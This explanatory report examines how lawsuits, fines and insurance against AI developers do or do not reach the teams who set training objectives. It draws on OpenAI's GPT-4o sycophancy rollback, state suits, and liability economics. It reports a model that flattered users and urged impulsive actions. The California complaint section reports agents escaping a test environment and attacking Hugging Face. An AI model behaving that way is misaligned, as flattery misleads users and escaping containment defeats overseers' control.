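# How liability and regulatory costs reach the people who set AI training objectives

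## What are training objectives, who sets them, and what can the law cost a developer?

A training objective is what a developer optimises an AI model towards in training. In a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the objective shapes how readily the model agrees with people, what it refuses to do, and how it answers someone who mentions suicide. Researchers and engineers choose the objective, but when the model's behaviour leads to harm, the injured person or the state usually sues the company, and the company pays. Lawyers and economists generally hope that such costs will make firms take more care. An AI developer can only respond this way if the cost reaches, in some form, someone who can change what the model learns.

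### How post-training works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to shape how the model behaves.

After OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it described its training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first fine-tunes the pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts and OpenAI rates them. Over many prompts, this training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

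Each such rating is a reward signal. OpenAI uses several, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. People can't judge every practice answer by hand, so developers commonly train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would have judged the answer.

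With several signals, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is one signal's score for a response, each w is the weight on that signal, and training pushes the model towards responses with a high R. The weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.9 on the developer's main signal and 0.4 on a signal that predicts user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.70, even though nobody has asked for flattery or altered the main signal. The flattering answer wins whenever the approval signal carries more than 0.375 of the total weight.

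Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means pleasing a user at the expense of candour or the user's own interests. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

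Before a release, a developer runs evaluations, which are repeatable tests of a model's behaviour or ability. A launch gate is an evaluation or approval that a model must pass before release. In spring 2025 OpenAI had evaluations for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations, which mostly concerned malicious users, could block a launch. Staff also talked to each candidate model in what they called "vibe checks". The company then tried the candidate on a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing model. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

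The update did well in offline evaluations, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have supported their concern, and it launched the update based on the user data. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and a full rollback began on Monday 28 April. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but neither the balance of rewards nor any launch check enforced that rule. Lawyers who want a new legal duty to change a model face the same difficulty, because a written policy doesn't affect a model until someone turns it into a score or a test.

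### The people involved

OpenAI mentions expert testers and "experienced model designers" but does not name any teams. Developers divide the work differently, so the table shows a typical division of labour in a large developer and will not match any company's organisation chart exactly.

| Group | What it usually decides |
|---|---|
| Post-training | Which reward signals to use, how to weight them, which candidate model goes forward |
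| Model behaviour | What the spec requires, and what a good answer looks like in tone and candour |
| Safety | Which harms to test for, and what result counts as a pass |
| Product | Which features ship and when, and which user metrics count as success |
| Policy | What users may do with the model, and what the company tells legislators |
| Legal | How to read a statute, when to fight a case and when to settle |
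| Executives | Budgets, staffing, computing power, and launches on which the teams disagree |
| Board | Who runs the company, and how much risk it accepts overall |

In practice, these groups' responsibilities overlap. A product manager may propose the thumbs-up signal to make users happier, a post-training researcher gives it a weight, and the safety team notices a problem only if one of its tests covers it. Some developers also have approval committees that span the groups. A company's compliance department, whatever the company calls it, is the staff who interpret its legal duties and check that it meets them. They are generally closer in the organization to the lawyers than to the researchers. A complaint about a flattering chatbot may therefore go to a lawyer who doesn't know which weight produced the flattery, and never reach the researcher who set it.

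### Forms of legal cost

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, gives a fair idea of what a government can ask for. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) lists the state's requests as monetary damages, disgorgement, restitution, civil penalties, equitable and injunctive relief, and attorneys' fees. Damages compensate for harm. Restitution returns money to the customers who paid it, and disgorgement takes away profits the company made by breaking the law. A civil penalty is a fine, which a court can impose without proof of a particular loss. Most large cases end in a settlement, a negotiated sum that often comes with promises about future conduct and no admission of fault.

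Court orders work differently because they constrain what a company does and may require no payment. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks only an injunction. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development. If the groups won, the order would cost the five companies far more than most fines and would directly constrain the people who train models.

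A company also has to pay to defend a case, even when it wins. Staff have to find and preserve documents and answer questions under oath. Investigations cost money before anyone files a suit. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 over an episode in which OpenAI's software agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Newer AI statutes also require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, some within days. An incident here means an event in which a model caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not anybody sues. A report costs little to write, but it creates a record that a regulator or plaintiff may later use.

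Legal exposure is the total cost of possible lawsuits, fines, settlements and orders, each weighted by its likelihood, plus the cost of defence.

### The cases against OpenAI

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) counts dozens of private suits against OpenAI. The central ones are a group of California cases over GPT-4o, the model in the sycophancy episode. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve of these cases, which plaintiffs had filed in Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Several plaintiffs are suing on behalf of relatives who died.

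The lawyers who petitioned the Superior Court of California allege design defects, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". They predict that discovery will involve terabytes of data and depositions of numerous corporate witnesses. Depositions would be one of the few ways a lawsuit reaches a researcher in person, but the process is slow. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, and barred new discovery motions in the meantime. OpenAI had supported coordination, while two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, had opposed it. Coordination lets one judge settle shared questions once instead of twelve times, but a plaintiff whose case was ahead of the others has to wait.

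On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and other customers by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to increase engagement and build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. In the same week, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits, which it expects to join the coordinated proceeding.

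Engineering a chatbot to be agreeable is a matter of training objectives, and here it comes up in a consumer protection case. Deception law is an imperfect fit for training objectives because it penalizes a company for the gap between what it promised and what it sold. The company can narrow that gap either by changing the model or by promising less.

Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) says it is unusual that the state is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Florida had also named Altman in its suit, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported in June. California's suit on 16 November, reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), brought the number of states that have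 sued to eleven.

California's case differs from the others because it concerns conduct before release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Hundreds of agents escaped that environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

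Several states want court orders that would effectively require outside approval before a launch. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) compares some of the October demands. No court has granted any of the demands listed below.

| State | Maximum sought per violation | Other demands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | $50,000 | Penalty rests on a state law about minors' online safety, with duties on age checks and parental controls | Radar Digital |
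| Iowa | $40,000 | No new tests of advanced models until third parties verify the safeguards; deletion of residents' data | Radar Digital |
| Texas | $10,000 | A court-appointed expert to approve new models; no access for minors | Smalley |
| Florida | $10,000 | Damages, disgorgement, an injunction | PPC Land |
| Idaho | $5,000 | No tests of advanced models outside secure, independently verified environments; incident reports | Radar Digital |

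### How large the sums are

The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation, so figures in the table that look trivial for a company of OpenAI's size can add up to a large sum. The newsletter writer theinnovationattorney notes in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that states need not prove harm to any specific consumer, and that penalties per violation can add up to more than any consumer class action settlement. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases put ChatGPT's weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025. If Iowans used it at the national rate, over 600,000 of them would be weekly users, and one $40,000 violation for each would come to more than $24 billion. A judge is very unlikely to count that way, but the two sides bargain over where the count should fall between one violation and 600,000.

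For comparison, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, as Fortune reported in December in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*

Fines under statutes written for AI are easier to predict. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers of frontier models, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). OpenAI takes in that much in about ten minutes. A fine of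 that size is too small to matter to the company financially, so if the RAISE Act changes how anyone trains a model, it will be because of publicity and the duty to report.

Settlements can be much larger. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and to strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and settled claims from nearly every state. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, presents the new suits as part of the same wave. An $18 billion settlement would take more than four months of OpenAI's revenue. That figure is better treated as a rough upper limit than as a forecast, because eleven states have less leverage than nearly fifty and the Meta settlement followed years of litigation.

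### What different sources can establish

Most of what outsiders know about how developers train models comes from interested parties. A company's own post is decent evidence of the procedure it describes, since a false description could expose the company to a deception claim, and it is most believable where it admits a fault. In its post, OpenAI said the April 2025 launch was "the wrong call", an admission that future plaintiffs could quote. But the post gives no figure for the weight on the thumbs-up signal, and its promises of better testing need confirmation from other sources.

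Leaked documents have the advantage of not being written for the public. A genuine one shows what someone at the company had written by a certain date. But engineers may have ignored it, and the leaker chose it from among others that might give a different impression. Interviews with insiders can partly fill this gap by explaining things people seldom write down, such as who won an argument and why a launch went ahead. However, each employee sees only part of the company, and those who talk to reporters have often left unhappy.

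Pleadings need the most care because they are detailed and confident, but one side wrote them to win. A complaint establishes what the plaintiff alleges and what remedy the plaintiff wants. The California Attorney General alleges the facts "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things the pleader does not know firsthand. An allegation deserves more weight when it rests on an internal document or an admission that the defendant could easily disprove. One example is California's assertion that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A judge's order deserves more weight still, but only on the point decided. Judge Murphy found the California cases complex enough to coordinate but made no finding on whether GPT-4o injured anyone.

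In an academic interview study, a researcher questions staff at several companies, usually under a promise of anonymity, and looks for patterns in their answers. This can reveal patterns that no single company would publish, such as engineers at different firms learning of their legal duties in the same roundabout way. However, readers cannot check these patterns against any named company, and the people who agree to take part may not be typical. They also describe their work from memory, which is weaker evidence than the training code or meeting notes.

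## Why might a fine on the company leave a training team's incentives unchanged?

Since the 1980s, economists have studied why a penalty on a company may not change what its staff do. They mostly had factories, ships and brokers in mind, but much of their reasoning also applies to AI developers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering an update to its chatbot. In this invented example, people use the updated chatbot slightly more, which earns the company an extra $0.01 per conversation. The update also adds two harmful responses per million conversations. One harmful response in 1,000 leads to a claim that the company has to pay, and each paid claim costs $10 million, lawyers included. The expected legal cost per conversation is:

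2/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × $10,000,000 = $0.02

Over a billion conversations, the company would earn $10 million from the update and pay two claims totaling $20 million. It would lose an average of one cent per conversation, so it should reject the update.

If managers judge the team that trained the update on usage, the team gets credit for the extra cent, but the two cents of expected cost don't count against it. It therefore ships the update, even if nobody on the team is reckless. Usage figures arrive within days, while the company pays an average of one claim per 500 million conversations, and the money comes from another budget. If courts doubled every award, the company's expected cost would rise to $0.04, but the team's incentives would stay the same.

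The team will choose as the company would only if the team's score falls by $10,000 for every harmful response, which is the $10 million claim multiplied by the one in 1,000 chance of paying it. The training reward also has to reflect this penalty, so if it counts the gain from an average conversation as one cent, it has to count a harmful response as a loss of one million cents. A researcher who sets the penalty by intuition is unlikely to make it close to a million times that gain.

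### Why a company can't simply pass the cost down

Enterprise liability makes a firm pay for the harm its staff cause, while personal liability makes the employee pay. The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser compared the two in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability for Accidents* (1982). In the simplest case the choice hardly matters, because a firm that pays for accidents can penalise careless staff through their contracts, and staff who are liable themselves will demand higher wages to cover the risk. But penalties only work if employees can afford them and the firm can tell who was careless.

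*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) analyzes what happens when employees can't afford to pay for the harm they cause. In its example, an accident causes $500,000 of harm. The probability of an accident is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which requires effort equivalent to a $2,000 cost. The firm pays for every accident, so it also wants the employee to take care, but the most it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of $32,323. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, an average loss of about $970. That is less than the $2,000 cost of taking care, so the employee is careless even though the firm is liable for all the harm.

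Polinsky and Shavell then suppose the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. Pay rises to $33,333 to cover the risk, and carelessness costs the employee 3% of $133,333, or $4,000, so the employee takes care. The firm's total cost per unit of output also falls, from $50,000 to $38,000, even with the higher wages. Texas and Florida are trying something similar by suing Sam Altman personally, although a chief executive is some steps removed from setting the reward weights.

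In the basic model, raising the firm's own penalty does not change its employees' incentives, because the firm was already doing all it could to influence them. Polinsky and Shavell allow some exceptions. If a firm sometimes escapes liability, courts should increase the damages to make up for it. For example, a firm held liable for only half the harm it causes should pay double damages when it is caught. A larger penalty can also lead a firm to monitor its staff more closely, or to pay them above the market rate so that they have more to lose.

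For AI, the most important exception is monitoring. In the basic model, the employer can't observe whether an employee took care and has to wait for an accident. An AI developer can keep its reward weights, test results and launch approvals, so executives can judge a decision long before anyone sues. This makes the company's limited power to punish a researcher less of an obstacle than in the basic model. It matters more whether anyone with authority reads those records with legal costs in mind.

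Punishing team members after the event would be a weak deterrent. Researchers who can train leading models can generally find other work easily, so they have less reason to fear dismissal. Blame is also hard to assign in a team. OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o problem to several changes acting together, so it would be difficult to say whose bonus should have been cut.

### Work that is easy to measure crowds out work that isn't

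A company could try to reward safety as well as usage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why this often fails. Their example is schools that pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expect these teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Their model has an employee who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who sees only imperfect measures of the results. With two tasks, pay is:

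pay = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

Here b is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of two tasks, and a₁ and a₂ are the rates of pay for each. Effort on one task leaves less for the other. Employees dislike risk to their income, so the employer has to compensate them for luck in the measurements, and this compensation grows with the noise in the measure and with the square of the rate. If x₂ is very noisy, the employer keeps a₂ low, but then a high a₁ draws effort away from the second task. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer should lower a₁ too, and that a flat salary is sometimes best even when x₁ is easy to measure.

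In the chatbot example, usage is x₁ and harm is x₂. A trial of one million conversations would contain two extra harmful responses on average, and about one in seven such trials would contain none. OpenAI faced a version of this problem with its sycophantic update, when it followed the user data.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs by how measurable the tasks are, so that one worker gets the tasks with clear results and strong incentives, and another gets the rest. Large developers do something like this when they separate product teams from safety teams. But a developer releases a single model whose training affects both usage and harm, unlike a school, which can teach basic skills and creative thinking in separate lessons. The two teams still have to agree on one launch, and the team whose results are easier to measure probably has the advantage.

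### Delay

A company may pay a claim over an update years after launching it. More than nine months after the sycophantic update, the California cases over GPT-4o had only reached the coordination stage.

Money due later counts for less today. If the company in the example pays its claims four years after launch and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the expected cost falls from $0.02 to about $0.014 per conversation, and the company still rejects the update. At 20% a year, the cost falls just below $0.01, and shipping the update becomes slightly profitable. A company that thinks it must win the market now or lose it for good may well act as if its discount rate were that high.

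Job changes weaken the effect of a delayed fine on individuals more than interest rates do. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, fewer than a third of the people who approved an update will still be there after four years. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) discusses this problem in ordinary companies. Pay based on short-run profits encourages staff to take profitable legal risks, especially if the company is more likely to suffer for them than they are. The paper cites studies that found certain corporate crimes were more common where pay or performance reviews depended on short-run results. Pay based on long-run profits should help, but it is hard to arrange when staff move often, and a manager may have retired or joined another firm by the time the wrong comes to light.

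### When a larger fine discourages monitoring

Larger fines can also discourage a company from looking for its own problems. In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, employees commit five offences if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one of the five. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine, F. With monitoring, employees commit only three offences, but the authorities detect half of them, partly because monitoring produces evidence they can obtain. The firm now expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring, so it is better off not monitoring, however large the fine.

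Arlen and Kraakman propose reducing the penalty for a firm that monitors, investigates and reports properly, but keeping it high enough that the firm still bears the cost of the harm. This requires courts to know what good monitoring looks like, although Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh firm-wide penalties can discourage monitoring in professional firms such as accountancies.

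How far this applies to AI depends on what monitoring achieves. If monitoring cut the offences from five to one, the firm would expect half a fine instead of a whole one, and a large enough fine would make monitoring worthwhile. Testing a model is often closer to this case, because an evaluation that finds a fault lets the developer fix it before release, whereas recording a broker's calls works mainly by making the broker afraid of getting caught. The perverse incentive remains strong when a developer expects to find faults that it can't or doesn't want to fix, because the test results may then become evidence against it.

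### Ways to put the cost back

Internal charging comes closest to the theory. The finance department estimates how many harmful responses an update will produce and deducts $10,000 for each from the product's results. The product team can then weigh revenue against harm. But someone has to estimate the $10,000 figure, and a developer has few past claims to base it on. If the lawyers guess that one harmful response in 2,500 leads to a paid claim, the charge falls to $4,000, the expected cost falls to $0.008 per conversation, and the product team releases the update.

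The company also has to count the harmful responses. Suppose an automatic grader catches all of them but wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. Among a million responses, it would flag the two extra harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. A model trained against this grader would learn mostly to avoid whatever the flagged harmless responses have in common, perhaps any mention of illness or grief.

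A company can give employees a personal stake in avoiding incidents by deferring their bonuses, cancelling them after an incident or paying them in shares, whose value should reflect future lawsuits. But an employee who owns 0.001% of the company bears only $100 of a $10 million claim, far less than a good performance review is worth. Paying everyone above the market rate gives employees more to lose if they are dismissed, but the company must also pay the premium to all the staff who never cause an accident. Courts can't easily order a better scheme either. As Arlen and Kraakman point out, a pay plan that rewards good performance will also tend to reward profitable misconduct, and a judge would struggle to tell the two apart.

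A company can give a person or committee the power to veto a launch, so that the training team has to satisfy them, without putting a price on the possible harm. However, a reviewer can act only on problems that a test or a colleague brings up. Reviewers also tend to get blamed for harm and get no credit for revenue, so they have reason to block too many launches. Executives who tire of this may start to overrule them.

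Hard limits apply a point Holmstrom and Milgrom make about bureaucracy, that an employer can use constraints where it can't measure performance well enough to reward it. A developer might forbid any update that adds more than one harmful response per million conversations. The rule would correctly stop the update in the example. It would also stop an update that added the same two harmful responses but earned an extra $0.05 per conversation, which would leave the company $0.03 ahead after legal costs. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks a company should trade injuries for revenue at all. A limit also gives the team no reason to do better than it requires, and rates this low are hard to test. Still, a limit enforced by a veto is probably the easiest of these arrangements to run, because nobody has to agree on a dollar figure.

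### Insurance as a buffer

Everything so far assumes that the company bears the full cost. If an insurer pays 60% of each claim, the company's own expected cost falls to $0.008 per conversation. This is less than the $0.01 it gains, so the company now wants to ship the update too. Any insurance that covers more than half of each claim would have the same effect.

That holds only while the premium stays the same. If the insurer learns about the update and raises the premium by the $0.012 per conversation it expects the update to cost it, the company again pays $0.02 and rejects the update. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that insured firms take proper care when insurers can observe and price their precautions, but that insurance otherwise weakens their incentive to do so. In his examples, an insurer can easily verify a safety device but would struggle to verify how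 well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, draws the same distinction for insurance that the law requires firms to buy.

Reward weights are fairly hard for insurers to monitor. An insurer can ask for evaluation results but can't easily tell whether the evaluations test for the right things. Commercial policies also commonly run for a year, and a developer may retrain its chatbot several times in that period. An insurer that inspected ChatGPT at the start of 2025 would not have seen the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added that spring.

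The largest developers seem to have little insurance compared with the claims they face. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One person said the figure was much too high, but according to Insurance Journal (2025) all the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* adds that OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance funded from about $60 billion of investors' money, and that Anthropic was using its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much of that settlement Anthropic pays directly. These accounts all rely on one newspaper's unnamed sources, so the exact figures deserve caution.

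If the $300 million figure is right and the policy covers injury claims, it would pay for thirty claims of $10 million each. The suits already filed against OpenAI could exhaust that cover, leaving the company to pay any further claims in full. Insurance is therefore probably a minor reason why legal costs don't reach training teams at the biggest developers. It may matter more at smaller developers, where a single policy could cover most of the likely claims.

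### Insurance as a source of conditions

In theory, insurers could charge less for safer AI training. In 2026, many American insurers were instead preparing to exclude the risk. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary liability policies used to cover AI losses because they didn't exclude them. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. One applies specifically to coverage for products and completed work.

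Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through both general and professional liability policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, who says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, since her company hopes to supply insurers with the evidence to price AI risk. In Britain, however, some insurers are adding explicit AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

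Insurers have sensible reasons to hold back. They have little loss history, and Lyons points out that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims. Chatbots are an extreme case, because a change in reward weights affects every conversation at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from the many customers without losses pay for the few who have them.

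Most of the exclusions will affect businesses that use AI before they affect the companies that train it. A bank that loses its insurance cover for chatbot errors may ask the developer to accept the liability by contract or to show it test results. Such requests would give developers a commercial reason to care about harm, though they would reach the sales team first. An exclusion by itself sets no safety conditions, because an insurer that has declined a risk has no reason to ask how a developer trains its models. Self-insurance improves a company's incentives by leaving it with the full cost of each claim, but it also means that no outside insurer inspects the company's work.

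### Losses larger than the company

Even a company with no insurance may ignore part of a very large loss. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, and so takes no more care than if the harm were $30,000. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a person who takes proper care then owes nothing, which is a stronger reason to take care.

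The leading developers can pay for lawsuits of the present size, but a catastrophe could cost more than they have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for its public share sale as showing $131 billion on hand. Suppose a release had a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be $10 million, but if $131 billion were all Anthropic had to lose, its expected cost would be only about $1.3 million. Anthropic also warns in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from later claims by investors, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.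 But if one happened, neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay for all of it, and an internal charge based on expected legal costs would be far too low.

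## Do lawsuits reach product designers in other industries?

Economists can explain why a fine might never affect the people who design a product, but researchers have to study real organisations to find out whether it does. Only a handful have done so, mostly at manufacturers, hospitals, police departments and prisons. They found that some organisations routinely study the claims against them and change how they work as a result, while staff at others don't know how often their organisation is sued.

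### Manufacturers

*Designing Safer Products* (1983) is an early study by George Eads and Peter Reuter for RAND, an American research institute. They interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers about how their firms had responded to pressure to design safer products, including pressure from product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, quotes Eads and Reuter's observation that firms saw product liability suits "as essentially a random influence". The two firms with the most suits took steps to keep litigation from influencing design.

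A firm that fears lawsuits but regards each one as bad luck may spend more on safety in general, yet its designers won't learn which part to change. Firms do have some reason to keep designers away from litigation, because the size of an award tends to depend more on the severity of the injury than on how badly the firm behaved. A designer who set priorities by award size would often fix the wrong fault. But a designer who never sees a claim doesn't learn about the accident behind it. Eads and Reuter's evidence is more than forty years old, and it came from safety officials, who know what they pass on to designers but not necessarily what the designers do with it.

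Later work found that liability does affect some products. *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (Garber, 1993) combined interviews at three major drug companies with simulations and other data. It found that liability had encouraged firms to invest in safer designs for medical devices, but had also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally thought were beneficial. Executives can withdraw a product without involving a designer. A second RAND publication, *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998), concluded that the effects vary widely between industries and called the American system "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism".

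Polinsky and Shavell (2010) are more sceptical in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They argue that firms already lose sales when their products hurt people, and often have to meet safety regulations, so for many products liability may add little incentive to improve safety. This argument applies less well when customers like the dangerous feature, as the trial users of OpenAI's sycophantic update did.

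### The General Motors ignition switch

In early Chevrolet Cobalts, a driver could accidentally knock the ignition out of position, which cut the car's power and disabled its airbags. More than a dozen people died. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom General Motors' board hired to investigate, reported in May 2014 on why the company had taken so long to act. Schwartz uses this report and press coverage to show that several people at the company each knew part of the answer.

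In 2006, as reports of stalls and crashes increased, the supplier proposed a new design for the switch, and one engineer at General Motors approved it. The engineer reportedly told nobody else at the company, and General Motors did nothing about the cars already on the road. The new switch kept the old one's identification number, so the parts records did not show the change.

The engineers who investigated the stalls knew that older Cobalts lost power and newer ones didn't, but they couldn't work out why. According to Valukas, they never took apart a good switch and a bad one to compare them. Valukas wrote that the issue "passed through numerous hands at GM, from engineers to investigators to lawyers", but that nobody raised it with the company's leaders.

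The explanation came from a lawsuit that Brooke Melton's parents filed in 2011, after she lost control of her 2005 Cobalt and died. Their engineer, Mark Hood, dismantled the switch from her car and compared it with a new one from a local dealer. The two had the same part number but different designs. Hood called this work "nothing extraordinary in scope", yet neither General Motors nor the federal road safety regulator had done it. The discovery set off a recall of 2.6 million cars.

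General Motors had assigned people to investigate the problem, but it had no reliable way to connect complaints about a car with changes to the car's design. A heavier penalty might have made the investigators try harder, but they needed a fact that a colleague already had. Valukas's findings about who knew what call for some caution, because he was working for the board, and senior managers had an interest in a finding that nobody had told them. The two different switches with the same part number are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's word.

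In aviation, plaintiffs' experts have also found causes that official investigators missed. After a Cessna crashed in December 2004, the National Transportation Safety Board couldn't determine the cause. Two experts in the family's lawsuit later examined the wreck and found a small hole in an oil line, and the board adopted their explanation. Schwartz suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers often have more money and motivation than other investigators, as well as the power to demand documents and question people under oath.

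### A shop, a hospital and a prison system

Most claims never get an investigation like Hood's. Someone records them, gathers statements, and negotiates a payment or prepares a defence. Schlanger (2008), in *Operationalizing Deterrence*, asks whether this routine work, known as claims management, also prevents accidents. Organisations do it to save money, but it gives them specialist staff, written procedures, information about accidents and frequent reminders that things go wrong, any of which might make them safer.

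Schlanger studied a large retailer, hospitals, and jails and prisons. The retailer study rests mostly on one long telephone interview in 2005 with the company's head of risk management. For hospitals she used interviews and published sources, and for prisons she added her own observations. She presents the cases as a source of hypotheses, not as proof. The table lists her figures for the size of the problem in each setting.

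| Organisation | Claims per year | Lawsuits per year | Annual cost | Cost relative to sales or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 2004 | 500 | 15 | $3 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Large academic hospital, 2006 | 100–150 | 50–100 | $14 million, including insurance and defence | 1 in 70 |
| Federal Bureau of Prisons, 1992–98 | 4,000 | 400 | About $2.2 million | 1 in 1,200 |
| California prisons, 1999 | No figure | 585 | $6.2 million | 1 in 750 |

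The retailer, which Schlanger calls Acme, charges claims back to the store where they happened. Each claim takes $20,000 off the store's recorded profit, although the average claim costs the company only $6,000. The charge reduces the store manager's annual bonus by $300 to $500, or about 2% of the charge. The company also adds $250 to a store's party fund for each quarter without an accident and another $1,000 for a full year. These sums are small, but they give people at the store a reason to notice accidents and claims.

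Acme has more than 150 stores and 500 claims a year. The average store has about three, too few to reveal much of a pattern, so a manager can't tell what to fix from the store's own claims. Acme therefore has managers send a file on every accident, with statements and photographs, to a central office that looks for patterns across all the stores. Files from Florida showed that stores were slow to change their floor mats after rain, so customers tracked in water and people slipped. According to the head of risk management, the company corrected the problem and such claims fell.

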